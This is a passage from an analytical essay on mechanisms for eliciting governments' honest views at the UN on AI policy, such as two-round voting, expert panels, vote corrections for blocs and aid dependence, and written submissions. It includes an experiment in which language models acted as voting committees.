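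Suppose 40 of 193 states are committed supporters, 30 are committed opponents, and the rest have the pandemic signals. The uncommitted states predict between 61 and 66 percent support. Actual support would be about 78 percent if the risk is high and 59 percent if it is low, so the mechanism should again choose correctly. Its answers are also more informative than ordinary votes, since a government can say the evidence moved it towards a proposal it still opposes.

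The mechanism handles only two options, and everyone must know how many voters are committed to each side. Schoenebeck and Tao proved that without this knowledge, no mechanism that ignores voters' identities can reliably both keep voters honest and find what the majority wants. Committed supporters can pose as open-minded voters whose evidence favours the proposal. Nobody at the UN knows how many voters are committed, and few governments would admit that no evidence could change their minds.

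The question must also have a factual answer. If more governments than expected say that AI systems should discuss banned books, this may show only that governments misjudged one another's views.

### Voting twice

Han and colleagues worry that people may not trust such an elaborate scheme. In *The Art of Two-Round Voting*, they propose a simple poll followed by a binding vote. Uncommitted voters report their signals in the poll, see the total along with everyone else, and then vote for whatever seems best to them.

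If all 193 members took part in such a poll in the pandemic example, about 174 would report "high" if the risk was high and about 116 if it was low. By Bayes' rule, a member should support the policy in the second round if at least 150 members reported "high". The total would almost never fall on the wrong side of that threshold by chance, so nearly everyone would then vote correctly. Han and colleagues proved that this behaviour is approximately an equilibrium in large groups, even if voters can form coalitions. The two rounds would also separate evidence from conclusions, which a single vote mixes.

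The Assembly already votes twice on many texts, first in committee and then in full session. But both votes are public and on the same question, so governments are not reporting their evidence in the first, and a government that changes its vote may have to explain why. In a poll designed to collect that evidence, each government would report which way its evidence pointed, and only the total would be published.

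Two-round voting also needs independent signals, a shared starting estimate and no committed majority. Committed voters have an incentive to push their side in the poll, so the others need to know how many poll answers to discount. A bloc that agreed on its answers beforehand would distort the poll more, and the second round would be as open to bribes and threats as any other public vote.

Han and colleagues tested their idea on AI models acting as a 40-member hiring committee, running 50 trials for each set of conditions. When good impressions of the candidate were common whether or not the candidate was qualified, committees of DeepSeek R1 models that knew the exact probabilities chose correctly 56 percent of the time with one round of voting and 88 percent with two. Committees of GPT-4o models chose correctly 50 and 48 percent of the time. R1 is a reasoning model and GPT-4o isn't, which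 suggests that a poll helps only voters who can interpret its results. Both models are now well behind the best ones, and neither had allies to consider when voting.

### Experts in place of delegates

An assembly could also leave a question to experts who serve in a personal capacity, meaning they don't represent their governments or take instructions from them. Members of the UN's scientific panel on AI serve on these terms. In principle, this removes the influence of both bloc discipline and payments to governments.

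The best evidence on how independent such people are comes from international courts. Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo found in 2005 that judges at the International Court of Justice favoured the states that had appointed them, and also states about as rich as their own. Erik Voeten's 2008 study of the European Court of Human Rights was more encouraging. He found no sign that judges systematically favoured geopolitical allies, but some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to side with their own governments. If so, a single long term should help, because an expert who can't be reappointed has less reason to please anyone. (The European court adopted one in 2010.)

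Governments can also regain control when an expert body publishes its findings. Scientists write the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. In 2014 they removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the figures stayed in the full report. The chapters of the full report are therefore a better source for the experts' own view than the summary.

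Experts are also a better source on questions of fact than on questions of value. A panel can estimate how often AI systems deceive their users, but knowing this doesn't give its members special authority on when a system should keep a secret from the police. The UN panel's reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. Even if such a panel did answer questions of value, an observer would learn what its 40 experts thought and still not know what the 193 governments thought.

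### Correcting votes afterwards

If governments keep voting in public, researchers can try to correct the results, for example by giving a bloc's common vote less weight. With the earlier figures for a bloc that pools its members' views, the EU's 27 votes would count as about four. But nobody knows how reliable governments' judgments are on real resolutions. The correction would also treat members that each thought hard about the question the same as members that merely followed.

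For aid, suppose that 80 percent of recipients vote yes and that pressure turned a share b of those who would have voted no. The honest level of support is then

T = (0.80 − b) / (1 − b)

The formula gives 78 percent if b is 0.1, 71 percent if b is 0.3 and 60 percent if b is 0.5. Existing studies of aid and votes can't establish which value of b is right, and the formula doesn't show which governments changed their votes.

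A correction should mainly discount the votes that aid recipients cast with their patron, because the votes they cast against it are more believable.

A vote total that discounts the votes of blocs and dependent states is safest when it has no official effect. If it decided the result, bloc members could avoid the discount by coordinating less visibly, and a patron could pay states that the formula didn't list as dependent.

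### Speeches and written submissions

Speeches and written submissions are a second source of evidence about what governments think. In December 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons, and he published them the following year. A submission can explain what a government would accept and on what conditions, but writing one takes staff, and far fewer governments sent submissions than had voted on the resolution requesting them.

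Speeches and votes agree only roughly. After 2011, for example, EU members' speeches grew further apart but their votes didn't. Governments can also avoid taking a position in a speech, as many did at the shipping talks in spring 2026. Their silence may mean doubt, indifference or fear, so counting speeches also leaves some governments' judgments unknown.

A second source of evidence about a government's judgment, such as a submission, helps most if it is under different pressures from the vote. Suppose a vote and a submission each match the government's judgment 80 percent of the time, and that yes and no are equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent and the two agree, the probability that they match its judgment rises to 94 percent. If both came from another delegation's talking points, the probability stays at 80 percent. Researchers can check for shared talking points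 by looking for shared wording, and by comparing the submission with the government's own laws, which are harder to copy as a favour to another state.

The Secretary-General could ask for submissions on specific cases, such as what an AI system should do when a citizen asks for help organising a banned protest. Governments that all voted for "trustworthy" AI would then have to explain what they meant by it.
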